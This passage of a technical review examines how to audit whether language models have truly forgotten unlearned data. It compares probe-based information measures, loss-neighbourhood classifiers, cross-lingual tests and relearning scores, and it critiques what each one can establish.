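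However, the shared information concerns whether a text was in the forget set, not its content. It could show that a model had been trained on a customer's email without revealing anything about her address. The measure also doesn't fully exclude traces of unlearning. One probe might identify the forget-set texts because the original model had memorised them, and the other because unlearning had disturbed the unlearned model's activations on them. The two probes would still agree, so the measure would count the information as shared.

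The removed and the shared information should add up to $I(Y;B)$, which depends only on the original model and so should be the same for every unlearning method. But on Llama, the published figures add up to 0.63 bits for reversed training and 0.89 for RMU. This 0.26-bit discrepancy is larger than many of the differences between methods, so their exact ranking is unreliable. The gap between the worst methods and the retrained models is probably too large for such errors to explain.

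RMU's low score is the least convincing part of the ranking, because RMU leaked heavily to the generative probes and recovered more than any other method in the relearning tests on Llama 3.2 1B. Goel and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, so a low value is not enough to pass an unlearned model, though a high value is a reason to fail it.

### The loss around a text

Confidence in a text describes the model's behaviour at a single point. Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025), in *REMIND*, also measure the loss on slightly altered versions, made by randomly replacing some tokens with others of similar meaning. These invented numbers show what that can add:

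| Text | Loss of the text | Losses of four variants |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | 0.8 | 2.1, 2.9, 1.7, 3.4 |
| Never seen | 3.0 | 3.9, 2.8, 4.4, 3.3 |
| Unlearned, case A | 3.0 | 3.1, 3.0, 3.2, 3.1 |
| Unlearned, case B | 3.0 | 1.3, 1.6, 1.1, 1.5 |

The last three texts have the same loss, so an audit based on confidence can't tell them apart. The retained text lies in a sharp valley because the model has learned its exact wording, and each change makes the text less predictable. In case B, unlearning has suppressed only the exact wording. The loss falls when the words change, which suggests that the model can still predict the content. In case A, unlearning has raised the loss to nearly the same level over the whole neighbourhood, so the surface is flat and the choice of words makes little difference.

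Cohen and colleagues summarised each neighbourhood in 14 numbers, including the average loss, its spread and its steepness, then trained a simple classifier on these numbers to label texts as retained, forgotten or never seen. They tested it on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, with versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B unlearned by six methods, including RMU and SimNPO. Forgotten texts mostly looked like case A, with flatter neighbourhoods than both retained and unseen texts.

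The average AUC for identifying forgotten texts was about 0.8, compared with 0.49 for the plain loss, and it was still just above 0.7 when the test used paraphrases. The AUC varied widely between settings. With logistic regression as the classifier, it was 0.95 for RMU with Llama 3 on WMDP. For SimNPO, it was 0.79 on TOFU with 20 forgotten authors and 0.71 on the MUSE news articles, but only 0.58 on TOFU with ten forgotten authors and 0.59 on the MUSE books.

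The high scores on WMDP may be partly due to the choice of texts. WMDP has no set of unseen texts, so Cohen and colleagues used its test set, which may differ from the other texts in form or subject. Running the classifier on the original model would have shown how well it separated the sets before unlearning.

Cohen and colleagues interpret the flat neighbourhoods as residual memorisation, but their results don't establish this. Unseen texts have uneven neighbourhoods, and forgotten texts should too after perfect unlearning. Unusual flatness therefore suggests that the model differs from a retrained one, which they did not test. But heavy-handed suppression could also leave flat neighbourhoods, even if the information were gone. The test follows Feng's first principle, since the auditor only measures losses and adds nothing to the model.

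### Asking for the same fact in another language

A provider might unlearn an English record and test the model only in English, although its users also write in Spanish and Hindi. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, examined this with a translated version of TOFU. They used UNLEARN, a method that identifies the part of the weights most closely tied to a set of facts and subtracts it. They tested each language with TOFU's forget quality and counted a p-value above 0.1 as a pass. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B with 20 forgotten authors:

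| Language of unlearning | Language of questions | p-value | General performance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.257 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| English | Spanish | 0.197 | 0.59 → 0.51 |
| English | Hindi in Latin script | 0.174 | 0.53 → 0.41 |
| English | Hindi | 0.040 | 0.41 → 0.28 |
| Hindi | Hindi | 0.154 | 0.41 → 0.38 |
| Hindi | English | 0.002 | 0.62 → 0.43 |

The model unlearned in English passed the test in English, Spanish and romanised Hindi but failed in ordinary Hindi script. Aya 23, another multilingual model, had almost the same p-value in Hindi script (0.0398). Unlearning in Hindi carried over poorly to English.

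Lizzo and Heck's test doesn't quite support their conclusion that information can remain accessible in one language after a model appears to have forgotten it in another. A low p-value means that the truth ratios differ from those of the retrained model, and either memory or damage to the model can cause that difference. In both failed cases in the table, the model had also lost about 31% of its general performance in the language of the questions. The model's actual answers would show whether it still gave the forgotten facts or had only become worse at Hindi.

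Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, the larger study behind these results, found that unlearning in several languages at once carried over better to a language left out of the process. (It describes forget quality as a comparison with the *original* model, under which a high p-value would be a sign of failure. The later paper's description matches TOFU's own definition.)

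In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) scored the models' answers by having a separate model judge whether each one matched the correct answer in meaning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on TOFU in one of five languages, then used preference training to make the models answer "I don't know" about two authors. After fine-tuning in English, Qwen scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about these authors but only 10 to 15 in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. A low score in another language can therefore mean that the model never gave the fact in that language.

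Unlearning the authors in German lowered Qwen's score from 11 to 7 on German questions and from 93 to 76 on English ones. A provider that tested only in German would have seen a very low score while most of the answers were still available in English. Those English answers are clear evidence of retained information, and the test gave the model only ordinary questions.

Unlearning in English reduced the English score to about 3. Xiang and colleagues then used questions about *other* authors to estimate how unlearning changes the activations in general, and reversed that change while the model answered. This recovered about 50% of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random changes of the same size recovered much less.

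The correction came from other authors, so it could hardly have supplied the missing facts. Xiang and colleagues did use the forgotten questions to choose its strength and position, but choosing one of 1,000 possible settings adds at most 10 bits of information, far too few to encode the answers to 40 questions. Applying the same correction to a retrained model would still be useful because it would show how many right answers come from guessing once the model stops saying "I don't know".

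They also found that the unlearned model's activations didn't return to where they had been before fine-tuning. This is much weaker evidence, because a retrained model's activations would also have moved as it learned about the other 198 authors.

### Building a score for one text

An audit of hidden information should give a high score only when the model has retained something about the text. The relearning tests with a retrained control and the experiments of Xiang and colleagues detect retained information most convincingly. REMIND and the p-values of Lizzo and Heck respond to any difference from a retrained model, so a provider that removed all the information but damaged the model could still fail the audit. The two kinds of probe are more convincing than REMIND and the p-values but less convincing than the first group, because one lacks a retrained control and the other measures membership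 rather than content.

Goel and colleagues already propose a score for single queries. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities, according to probes on the original and the unlearned model, that the query belongs to the forget set. Then

$$\text{risk}(x) = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}\,\big(1 - |p_1 - p_2|\big).$$

For a question about one author in TOFU, the two probes scored 0.92 and 0.85, and the risk was 0.82. For a question about another author, they scored 0.95 and 0.17, and the risk was 0.12 because the second probe no longer identified the question. When the Llama model that had been through RMU unlearning declined to answer high-risk questions, its forget quality rose from 0.72 to 0.83 and its general performance fell from 0.51 to 0.49.

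That makes the score useful as a filter but doesn't validate it as an audit, because Goel and colleagues did not check whether texts with higher scores were easier to recover. The auditor also needs a labelled forget set to train the probes, and a single customer's email can't provide one.

Relearning is a more direct way to score a text. The auditor would briefly train the unlearned model on retained data, record how much the extraction strength of each forgotten text rises, and subtract the rise that the same training produces in a retrained model. If an answer went from 0.10 to 0.45 in the unlearned model and from 0.06 to 0.07 in the retrained one, its score would be 0.34. One training run would cover every text in the forget set. A provider without a retrained model could use similar unseen texts as a rough control, but these would give only an average baseline, as in Hubble.

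Chen and colleagues report averages over whole forget sets, so their results don't show how noisy such a score would be for one text. Researchers could test this on the existing models, for example by measuring how often a forgotten answer's strength rises more than that of an unseen answer in the same model. A high score would then be good evidence that a deletion had failed. A low score would still be ambiguous, because the auditor might have used too little training or the wrong format, or the model might be too damaged to recover.

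None of these experiments tested a text that appeared once in pretraining, which may leave very little hidden information. WMDP covers whole fields of knowledge instead of single texts, and the studies that used it had no comparison model pretrained without that knowledge.
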